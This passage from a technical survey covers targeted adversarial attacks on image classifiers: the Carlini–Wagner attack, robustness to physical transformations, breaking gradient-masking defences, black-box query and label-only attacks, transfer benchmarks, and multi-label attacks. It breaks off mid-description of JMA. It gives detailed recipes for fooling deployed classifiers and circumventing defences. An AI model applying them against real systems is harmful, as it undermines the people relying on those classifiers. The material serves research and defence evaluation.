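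minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max(max zᵢ − z_t, −κ), where the inner maximum covers every class i except t

The optimiser adjusts w, which can take any real value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel values in x′ always lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use an ordinary optimiser without a box constraint. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which adapts its step size to each variable. Clipping can work poorly with optimisers like Adam because they carry momentum from earlier steps. In practice, the change of variables made little difference. For random targets on handwritten digits, the mean distance was 3.47 with it and 3.41 with projection.

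The function f is a margin loss, equal to the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the third class is the target, f is 2. It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and the confidence constant κ sets how far past that point the attack continues. If κ is 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds the next highest by 5, which with three classes gives the target a probability of at least 98.7%. If κ is 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, where a slight later change to the image can undo it.

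Here c multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change, so raising it makes the attack more likely to succeed. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were then larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. That is 200,000 steps per image, compared with 20 for the iterated sign method at a budget of 16 grey levels.

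Changes this small can disappear when the attacker saves the image, because each pixel value has to be a whole grey level. Carlini and Wagner round the values and, if the classifier no longer gives the target label, adjust one value at a time until it does. This search never failed in their tests.

The ℓ∞ version needs a different size term because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a limit, and lower the limit by 10% whenever all the changes fall below it. Their ℓ∞ changes were about as large as those of earlier attacks, but their ℓ2 changes were between a tenth and a half the size of the best published ones.

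### How the choice of loss affects the gradient

The loss determines how much each logit influences the gradient with respect to the pixels. In the table, p is a probability and z is a logit, and the derivatives follow from the softmax formula.

| Loss | Formula | Derivative for the target's logit | Derivative for another logit zᵢ | Where it fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_t | p_t − 1 | pᵢ | As p_t approaches 1 |
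| Probability | −p_t | −p_t(1 − p_t) | p_t·pᵢ | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Margin | max(max zᵢ − z_t, −κ) | −1 | 1 for the strongest rival, otherwise 0 | Stops once the lead exceeds κ |
| Plain logit | −z_t | −1 | 0 | Never |

If the target class starts with a probability of one in a million, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit has a magnitude of almost 1, while that of the probability loss is about one millionth. When the target's probability reaches 99%, both magnitudes are about 0.01.

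Carlini and Wagner found that, on digits with random targets, losses built on probabilities reached the target only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its images were on average 25% farther from the originals than those made with the margin loss. They attribute the failures to the gradient's size, which grew from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to ½ near the boundary. A value of c high enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too high near the boundary.

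They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit a loss on the target label, because that loss has its strongest gradient at the start. A more likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the target rises, even after the target is the top class, whereas the margin loss with κ = 0 stops falling at that point. Sign methods ignore the gradient's size, so a fading gradient matters much less for them, at least until the computer rounds it to zero.

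The gradient of the plain logit loss never fades, but the loss ignores rival classes. In the earlier linear example, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), raising the second logit alone moves the input (2, 1.5) straight up, and class 2 wins after a distance of 0.5. The margin loss also lowers the first logit, which reduces the distance to 0.35. If a rival's logit rises faster than the target's, the plain logit loss improves at every step while the target falls further behind. The margin loss includes only one rival at a time, so it can alternate between two rivals when a step against one helps the other.

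### The smallest change or a fixed budget

L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are minimum-distortion attacks, which search for the smallest change that produces the target label. The sign methods and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which minimize the loss within a given budget ε. A minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for each image, and the share of distances below any ε is the success rate at that budget. PGD gives the success rate at only one budget and needs a new run for each additional one.

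A minimum-distortion attack produces an image just across the decision boundary, while PGD can use its whole budget to make the target class more probable. An attacker who wants a small change with some safety margin can set κ above zero. Labib and colleagues include a similar control in their targeted version of DeepFool, which keeps taking steps until the target's probability passes a chosen minimum.

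An attack with a fixed distance limit can be turned into one that minimizes distance, and vice versa. Carlini and Wagner got minimum distances from the sign methods by searching for the smallest successful ε. Their own attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though never more than a few minutes per image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later minimum-distortion attack that begins each restart at a random point half as far from the original as the best result so far.

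### Surviving rotation, compression and printing

A modest rotation undid the attack that made a classifier label Athalye's cat as guacamole. The more precisely an attack fits one set of pixel values, the more easily such changes undo it. Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial images that a network had confidently misclassified, printed them on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and counted how many regained their correct label. At a budget of 16 grey levels, printing and photographing undid 5.1% of the one-step untargeted attacks and 87.5% of the iterated targeted ones. The other 12.5% of the targeted images still received a wrong label, but not necessarily the target. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of iterated attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had much less effect.

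The remedy is to include the transformations in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over random transformations r:

maximise E[log p_t(r(x′)) − λ·d(r(x′), r(x))]

E is the average over r, d measures the visible difference between the transformed images, and λ sets its weight. At every step, the attacker draws a few transformations and averages the gradients computed through them. Averaging mostly cancels directions that work at only one angle, leaving those that work at many angles to accumulate.

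Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, gave each a random target and optimised over random scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. When they tested each result under 1,000 new transformations, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They also altered the surface colours of three-dimensional objects, treating rendering as a transformation. Across 200 combinations of object and target, the average was 83.4%.

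Finally, they printed two of these objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in only 2%. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. Two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the results show that a chosen label can survive printing errors, camera noise and a change of viewpoint. Making the label survive a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the input.

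JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient gives the attack almost no information about how to change the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) handles such operations with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If an operation g leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attack applies g as usual to compute the network's output, but computes the gradient as if g had no effect. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

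### Generators trained once for every class

All these attacks start a new search for each image. An attacker can instead train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbations. Sarkar, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, present two versions. UPSET takes only the target class t and outputs one perturbation R(t), which the attacker adds to any image:

x′ = clip(x + s·R(t))

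The factor s limits the size of the perturbation. Training lowers the sum of the cross-entropy loss on the target and w·‖R(t)‖₂², where a higher w favours smaller perturbations. ANGRI also takes the image as input, so it can adapt the perturbation to that image.

On four CIFAR-10 classifiers, UPSET reached the target 90% to 97% of the time and ANGRI 94% to 98%. These averages can hide targets that a generator never reaches. On handwritten digits, 0 and 1 were difficult targets, and UPSET stopped producing perturbations for those two digits when Sarkar and colleagues raised w. To train the generator, the attacker needs the gradients of the target network or of a surrogate, because the loss has to pass back through a classifier. Sarkar and colleagues' description of both methods as black-box therefore applies only after training.

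*Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues) extended the idea to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its multi-target adversarial network takes an image and a target label, and training pairs each image with a random target. Covering ImageNet took one network and 280,000 training iterations. Earlier generators handled one target each, so they would have needed 1,000 networks and 120 million iterations. The best version reached the chosen label in 99.22% of attempts against VGG-16 and 98.14% against ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. The attack was allowed a generous root-mean-square change of ten grey levels, or a PSNR of about 28 dB.

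Training the generator takes about 9 million passes through the attacked network, at 32 images per iteration. A 20-step attack uses 20 passes per image, so the generator saves computation only after attacking about 450,000 images. Its more practical advantage may be that the attacker no longer needs the network's gradients after training.

### Hidden gradients and false robustness

A gradient-based attack can fail because no small change to the input produces the chosen class, or because one does but the gradients don't help find it. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. It makes a network look robust even though adversarial examples exist close to the original input.

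Defensive distillation, an early defence, can reduce the gradient to zero. Defenders train a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and remove the division afterwards. The network learns to compensate with much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on one network. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, the third class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

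In the defence's original evaluation, attack success fell from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) modified a standard attack by scaling the softmax inputs back down and making two other small changes, and the attack then reached the target on 96.4% of images. The margin loss avoids the scaling problem because it uses logits directly, and Carlini and Wagner reached every target with it. Distillation increased the mean distance for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which is far less protection than the near-immunity the first results implied.

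Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness throughout the field in 2018. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all tested in the white-box setting and none with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which they traced to three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. BPDA replaces the derivative with an approximate one.
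- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network, so one gradient may point the wrong way. EOT averages over many.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the image. The attacker searches only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged, which removes the chain from the calculation.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had set. Against the two ImageNet defences, the attacks used random targets and reduced accuracy to 0%.

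A defender should be suspicious if a one-step attack outperforms an iterated one, or if an attack that doesn't use gradients outperforms a white-box attack. The attack success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. A defence that fails these checks has probably made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

Adversarial training held up against gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% at a budget of 0.031, or about eight grey levels. But a network trained this way still needs to be tested with attacks that use its own gradients. Han and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier further on their generator's images, and the success rate of one targeted attack fell from 99.40% to 12.34%. They had computed the attack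 on the original network, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker. Even the 12.34% is mostly chance, because the random targets seem to have included the correct label about a tenth of the time. Accuracy under attack and attack success on the original network add up to 109%, which couldn't happen if every target were an incorrect label.

In their 2026 experiments, which included networks hardened against attack, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger images were easier to attack and that forcing a chosen label required only modestly more distortion.

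## Reaching a chosen class without access to the model

Every method in the previous section needs gradients, which an attacker can't compute for a private classifier. The attacker must instead query the classifier or transfer adversarial examples from another model, and both are much harder when the attack needs to produce one particular label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the classifier returns a score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient from changes in the target's score. The simplest way is to nudge one pixel value up and down and compare the two scores. *ZOO* (2017) used such estimates to run the Carlini–Wagner attack without the network's parameters. But a 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values, so estimating one complete gradient this way would take 536,406 queries.

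Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. They draw n random noise patterns uᵢ, add each to the image and subtract it, and weight the pattern by the difference in the target's probability p_t:

g = (1/(2nσ)) · Σ [p_t(x + σuᵢ) − p_t(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. If "guacamole" has a probability of 1.03% with a pattern added and 0.99% with it subtracted, the pattern gets a small positive weight. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is zero. For small σ, the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient, and the attacker can use g in ordinary PGD.

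The estimate is poor at any one step. With 100 patterns and 268,203 values, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is about √(100/268,203), or 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over many steps, the errors mostly cancel while the small correct part accumulates. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random targets and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. They reached the target on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

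*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presents SimBA, which tries a fixed step in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and keeps whichever raises the target's probability. It doesn't estimate a gradient. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reached every randomly chosen target class, using 322 queries on average. Small images and only ten classes make this easier, and the changes were large, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.04. Carlini and Wagner needed 0.33 with white-box access to a different CIFAR-10 network.

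An untargeted attack can also benefit from choosing a target. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) starts SimBA or Square Attack without a target and commits to one wrong class partway through. SimBA keeps changes that lower the correct label's probability until it commits, then keeps changes that raise the selected class's probability. The study compares this with an untargeted run and with a run aimed from the start at the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed reached. In both cases with a target, the class is one that the search was already approaching, so the results don't show how hard it is to reach an arbitrary label. The study also counts iterations instead of queries, and SimBA's limit of 10,000 iterations allows roughly 14,000 to 15,000 queries.

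### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the classifier returns only its top label, the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the original picture. Small changes are informative only at a decision boundary, where they flip the label, so the attacker has to start from a picture that the classifier already assigns to the chosen class.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which can reach a chosen class without access to the model's internals. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat starts from random noise, because the classifier will usually give noise some label other than "cat". Noise is very unlikely to get one particular label out of 1,000, so a targeted attack starts from a picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class. An attacker who wants the label "guacamole" can begin with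 a real photograph of guacamole and gradually turn it into the cat.

At each step, the attack makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original picture constant, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still the target and discards it otherwise. It also adjusts the size of the random moves so that about half of them keep the label. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat in the picture, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

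The attack also needs a starting picture when a classifier returns scores for only its top few classes, because the target's score is hidden until the target is among them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of the target class and alternate between moving closer to the original and raising the target's probability. When the classifier returns no scores, they replace that probability with a count. They add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the classifier still returns the target label. This count works as a rough score because a point deep inside the target region keeps the label more often than one near the edge.

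Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get more from each label. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A binary search along the line between the current image and the original finds a point just inside the target region. At ImageNet size this takes about 26 queries.
2. The attack adds many tiny random patterns to that point. It averages the patterns, counting those that keep the target label as positive and the others as negative. The average approximates the direction that leads deeper into the target region.
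3. The attack moves in that direction, halving the step until the image has the target label, and then returns to the binary search.

The second step works only very close to the boundary. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a random pattern typically moves it towards or away from the boundary by only 1/388 of the pattern's length. If the boundary is much farther away than that, the classifier returns the same label for nearly all the patterns, and the labels give almost no information about the direction.

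Label-only attacks also work despite gradient masking. Defensive distillation made the gradients of a CIFAR-10 network useless to the fast gradient sign method, but the Boundary Attack still fooled the network with a change only about 1.5 times as large as it needed before distillation.

### What a chosen label costs in queries

Chen and colleagues ran their method with and without a target on the same images. Each target was a random wrong class, and each targeted run started from a random test image of that class. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image after a given number of queries. The classifier was a small convolutional network for the handwritten digits and a ResNet for the other datasets.

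| Dataset | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Handwritten digits | Targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Untargeted | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Targeted | 6.12 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
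| ImageNet | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack needed 20,000 queries to match the untargeted attack's result with 5,000. On ImageNet, the targeted attack still changed the image more after 20,000 queries than the untargeted attack did after 1,000. At that image size, the targeted distance of 10.95 is a root-mean-square change of about seven grey levels (a PSNR of 31 dB), while the untargeted distance of 0.84 is about half a grey level (53 dB).

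The 13-fold gap on ImageNet exaggerates how much farther away the target class is. With white-box access to Inception v3, reaching a random target class took only three times the distance of an untargeted attack. Most of the gap probably comes from an unfinished search. Chen and colleagues report that their attack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, and that an arbitrary starting picture can lead it into a poor local minimum. In Brendel and colleagues' experiments on VGG-19, targeted attacks needed a change about six times as large as untargeted ones with the Boundary Attack, and about three times as large with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Brendel and colleagues allowed far more queries, averaging 1.2 million for untargeted runs on ResNet-50.

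The Dalmatian example also makes the Boundary Attack look faster than it usually is. In Chen and colleagues' test, the attack's targeted images were still a median ℓ2 distance of 40.92 from the originals after 20,000 queries. A change of that size, about 27 grey levels, is plainly visible even if the picture no longer shows a Dalmatian.

The number of queries needed depends even more on what the classifier returns than on the algorithm. With the same budget of 0.05 and random targets, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. The success rates were 99.2%, 93.6% and 90%, respectively. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial service then charged, the median attacks would cost about $28, $120 and $6,500 per picture. A service can also limit the rate of queries or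 look for long runs of nearly identical images, as Chen and colleagues point out.

An attacker with a surrogate model can shorten the search. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) first attacks the surrogate, then uses the resulting image as the starting point for queries to the real classifier. This can save queries even when that image doesn't fool the real classifier.

### Why chosen labels transfer poorly

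In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large ImageNet networks, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never kept their target labels when transferred.

Targeted attacks transfer between models less easily than untargeted ones, partly because any wrong class counts as success for an untargeted attack. The way networks learn probably adds to the difference. Two networks trained on the same photographs both have to recognise cats, and they are likely to rely on many of the same features. A perturbation that weakens those features lowers the "cat" score in both. Training constrains which class comes next much less, because the loss on a cat picture depends on the total probability given to the wrong classes, not on their order. The networks therefore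 share more of the directions that lead away from "cat" than of those that lead to a chosen class such as "guacamole".

A small difference between the surrogate and the model under attack can make a targeted attack fail. Suppose the attacker uses the three-class linear classifier from earlier as a surrogate and moves the input from (2, 1.5), which both models put in class 1, to (−0.15, −0.05). The surrogate's logits become −0.15, −0.05 and 0.2, so it picks class 3, the target. The model under attack is identical except that its third logit is always 0.5 lower. Its logits for the new input are −0.15, −0.05 and −0.3, so it also stops picking class 1, but it picks class 2 instead of the target.

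### Ensembles, longer runs and the logit loss

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. If pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives the target, and αᵢ is its weight, the attacker has to

minimise −log(Σ αᵢ·pᵢ(t | x′)) + λ·‖x′ − x‖

where the weights add up to 1 and λ penalises large changes. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate does little to the others, so the search favours patterns that work on several. These are more likely to work on an unseen network too. With ensembles, Liu and colleagues found for the first time that a large proportion of targeted examples transferred with their labels. Later versions average the surrogates' logits or losses instead of their probabilities.

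Zhao and colleagues argued in 2021 that targeted transfer had looked harder than it was because researchers ran their attacks for too few iterations. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they found that even the ordinary iterated sign method transferred chosen labels well when it was given enough iterations and combined with simple transfer techniques. Replacing cross-entropy with the plain logit loss improved the results by a large margin. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) gives 300 iterations as an example of a long run, whereas Kurakin and colleagues used 10 or 20.

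Long runs help because an image that fools the surrogate may not fool another network. The surrogate gives the target class a probability of 99% once the target's logit leads the other classes, taken together, by about 4.6. If another network scores the same image a few units differently, that lead disappears. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked 50 adversarial images as they were optimised on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations, whereas with the logit loss it kept growing and the images transferred much better to VGG-16. The logit loss also raised the scores of other wrong classes, so later methods try to increase the target's lead directly.

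### Targeted transfer in 2026

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests many of these methods under the same conditions. It assigns a target label to each of 1,000 images and runs each attack for 300 iterations with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label for five attacks computed on ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the last column gives results for an adversarially trained network.

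| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 |

The stronger methods stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. CFM mixes the surrogate's internal features for the attacked image with those of unrelated clean images. Everywhere works on many small regions of the image, so that the target's features don't depend on one spot. L2T transforms the image before each gradient computation. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it does better than Everywhere on all seven unseen, undefended networks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, reaching the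 target 78% of the time on average, compared with 54% for Everywhere. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe Everywhere as the best method of its kind.

The attack using the logit loss reached only 57.2% of targets on its own surrogate. This is suspiciously low, since 300 white-box steps and such a large budget should be enough to reach nearly all of them. The implementation or settings may be wrong, so the table is weak evidence against Zhao and colleagues' conclusion.

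Ensembles alone no longer look sufficient for reaching a chosen class. The benchmark's plain untargeted ensemble attack caused errors on 32% to 68% of images across four transformers, but the targeted version reached its label on less than 1%, even though it ran for more iterations. Liu and colleagues' more encouraging results predate vision transformers. Newer methods create more varied surrogates, for example by sampling many versions of one network's weights. One of these methods, MBA, reached the target on 85.3% of images for VGG-16 and 14.8% for ViT.

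Targeted attacks on the adversarially trained network had success rates of 0.3% or lower, except for a method called OPS, which had a rate of 45.2%. That figure is close to the benchmark's untargeted rates for the same network, so it probably includes attacks that produced any wrong label.

### Adding the target to the picture

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, September 2026) drops the perturbation budget. The study uses an image generator to add a second object, the carrier, to the background of a picture. The generator then alters the whole picture, guided by ResNet-50's gradients towards the target class. The study pairs 20 subjects, such as a particular teapot or dog, with 30 ImageNet targets, making 600 combinations. It tests the results on five unseen networks and counts a transfer as successful if the target is among the network's top five labels.

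Without a carrier, the attack put the target first on ResNet-50 in 93.3% of cases, but it reached the top five on the unseen networks in only 2.2%, and first place in 0.2%. Three kinds of carrier gave different results, depending on how the researchers combined the carrier with the attack:

- With an object from another class, such as a minivan when the target was "ambulance", the top-five rate was 3% to 7%.
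- With such an object given some of the target's features, it was 3% to 15%.
- With the target object itself, it was 34% to 55%.

The highest rates are high largely because the picture contains the target. Before any attack, the unseen networks had the target in their top five for 36% of the pictures with a target carrier. The attack raised the average to 47%. The gradients do contribute something. Among pictures whose clean version lacked the target in the top five, the attack succeeded 17% to 26% of the time across the first and third kinds of carrier.

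The carrier also helps preserve the main subject's appearance. With strong guidance and every attack succeeding on ResNet-50, the subject's similarity to its original appearance measured 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 to 0.98 with a target carrier. In a separate test, three annotators labelled each of 5,400 attacked pictures, and the majority named the intended subject in all but two.

Jiang and colleagues support the transfer results with a theorem about an ideal classifier, whose probabilities reflect what a picture really contains. Let γ be the ideal probability of the target minus that of the strongest other class, and let κ limit the average divergence between real classifiers and the ideal one. If γ is positive, the probability that the target comes first on a randomly chosen real classifier is at least

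1 − 2κ/γ²

The proof is sound, but the important conclusion is built into the assumptions. The theorem assumes that γ doesn't fall as the carrier becomes more like the target and that κ is the same for every kind of carrier, so the lower bound has to stay level or rise. A higher lower bound also doesn't imply a higher success rate.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires γ to be positive, which means the ideal classifier must rank the target above the main subject. Yet people named the main subject in 99.96% of the pictures. If the ideal classifier gives the same labels, γ is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. The measured rates are still useful evidence that visible target features help an attack transfer, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

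### What transfer rates depend on

Every transfer rate depends on how closely the surrogate model matches the target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T had a transfer rate of 80.5% against VGG-16, another convolutional network, but 41.5% against ViT. Even networks with the same name can differ. Wang and colleagues warn that newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than older ones.

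Attacks also tend to work better when the surrogate and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which tested nine untargeted attacks using 181 models. Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates could underestimate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. The near-zero targeted success rates on the hardened network might therefore rise with a hardened surrogate, though Fenaux and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks.

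Even an attack computed on an exact copy of the target model can fail once the target is updated. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the attacker the first version of a network, which then learns new classes in stages, going from 10 classes to 100. A standard targeted attack computed on the first version produced the chosen class about 21% of the time on average. A method designed to keep working after the updates raised this to 50% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

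The benchmark's budget of 16/255 is eight times the one Athalye used to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, so its success rates don't show what a nearly invisible change would achieve. Success also depends on the target class. The benchmark assigns one target to each image, so an average of 50% could mean that half the targets are easy and the rest almost impossible.

Averages also need care because Wang and colleagues include the surrogate itself in each attack's overall figure. SU averages 10.8% overall, but only 3.4% over the other twelve models and defences. Picking the best result afterwards inflates the figures even more. Nine attacks of the same type as L2T averaged 11% success on ViT, while the best reached 41.5%. An attacker who can't see the target model's outputs doesn't know which attack or surrogate will work best. If five images, each made with a different surrogate,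 had independent 10% chances of success, at least one would get the chosen label 41% of the time, but the attacker would have to submit all five.

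## Forcing outputs with many parts: code words, label sets and transcripts

An ordinary classifier makes one decision, and a targeted attack succeeds when the target's logit exceeds all the others. Other networks produce outputs with many parts, such as a string of bits, a sentence, or a list of the objects in a picture. The attacker then needs a single perturbation that gets many parts right, and a change that corrects one part can spoil another.

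### Classes written as code words

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, trace error-correcting output codes to a 1995 paper by Dietterich and Bakiri. Each class gets a code word, a fixed string of n values, each +1 or −1. The network has one output per bit instead of one per class, and the classifier picks the class whose code word best matches the outputs. It can get a few bits wrong and still pick the right class. In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed the scheme as a defence because an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by raising one logit, whereas a decision based on code words depends on many logits.

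If f(x) is the list of n outputs, each between −1 and 1, and sₖ is the code word of class k, the probability of that class is

pₖ = max(f(x)·sₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(f(x)·sᵢ, 0)

The dot product f(x)·sₖ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results, so it measures how well the outputs fit the code word. Tondi and colleagues used Hadamard codes, in which any two code words differ in exactly half their positions. Suppose a 16-bit network's outputs match the code word for "cat" perfectly. "Cat" then scores 16 and every other class scores 0. The code word for "airplane" differs in eight bits, and flipping one of them lowers the score for "cat" by 2 and raises the score for "airplane" by 2. Four flips produce a tie, and a fifth puts "airplane" ahead by 10 to 6. The attacker therefore has to flip several bits, but the attack still works if three of the eight stay unflipped.

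The target shares every output bit with other classes, so pushing a bit towards "airplane" also pushes it towards every other class whose code word has the same value in that position. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack can use the scores f(x)·sₖ in place of logits, but at each step it compares only the target and the highest-scoring other class. Tondi and colleagues argue that this comparison guides the attack poorly when one bit affects many scores.

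### Label sets

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies to a picture. It converts each label's logit into a probability and reports the label if the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when the logit is positive. With 20 labels, there are 2²⁰ possible answers, or about a million.

Here there is no single target probability to raise. If the picture shows a person and the attacker wants the answer "car and dog", raising "car" to 99% does nothing to remove "person", because the labels don't compete. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) therefore extended the Carlini–Wagner attack with a margin term for every label:

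minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·Σⱼ max(0, κ − tⱼ·zⱼ(x + δ))

The value tⱼ is +1 if the attacker wants label j and −1 if not. Each term reaches zero once its logit is on the right side by a margin of κ, so the optimiser can work on the other labels.

The sum treats the labels as separate, but they share features inside the network. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel attacked one label at a time and recorded the effect on the others. The scores of labels that often appeared together in the training pictures tended to rise together under attack. A combination that breaks these patterns is harder to reach.

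With two labels, we can calculate how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Suppose the gradients of the "person" and "bicycle" logits both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Moving one logit by 1 while ignoring the other takes a perturbation of length 1. Raising both by 1 takes a perturbation of length 1.05. Raising "bicycle" by 1 while lowering "person" by 1 takes one of length 3.16, because the attacker has to rely on the few features that the two labels don't share.

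*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) describes the same conflict in real networks. Optimising only the labels to be changed often disturbs the others, and adding a loss to keep the others unchanged produces gradients that strongly oppose each other. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) found that preparing one perturbation per label and adding them up as needed also fails.

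The choice of labels matters even more when the budget is tight. When van Thiel attacked all 80 labels of a classifier at once with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, 14 of them ended with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, so the attack had used part of its budget on them without flipping them. Concentrating on a well-chosen subset raised the number of flipped labels by up to 131%. This helps an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, but an attacker who needs an exact set of labels can't drop the difficult ones.

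### The cheapest move in output space

Tondi and colleagues propose the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (JMA), which takes these shared features into account. It works out which outputs would decode to the target, then finds the one that needs the smallest change to the pixels.

1. **Describe the acceptable outputs.** Let d be the move from the current outputs f(x). If all code words have the same length, the target t wins when (f(x) + d)·s_t is at least (f(x) + d)·sᵢ for every other class i. Rearranged, this is one linear inequality per rival, d·(sᵢ − s_t) ≤ f(x)·(s_t − sᵢ). Together the inequalities form a system Ad ≤ b.
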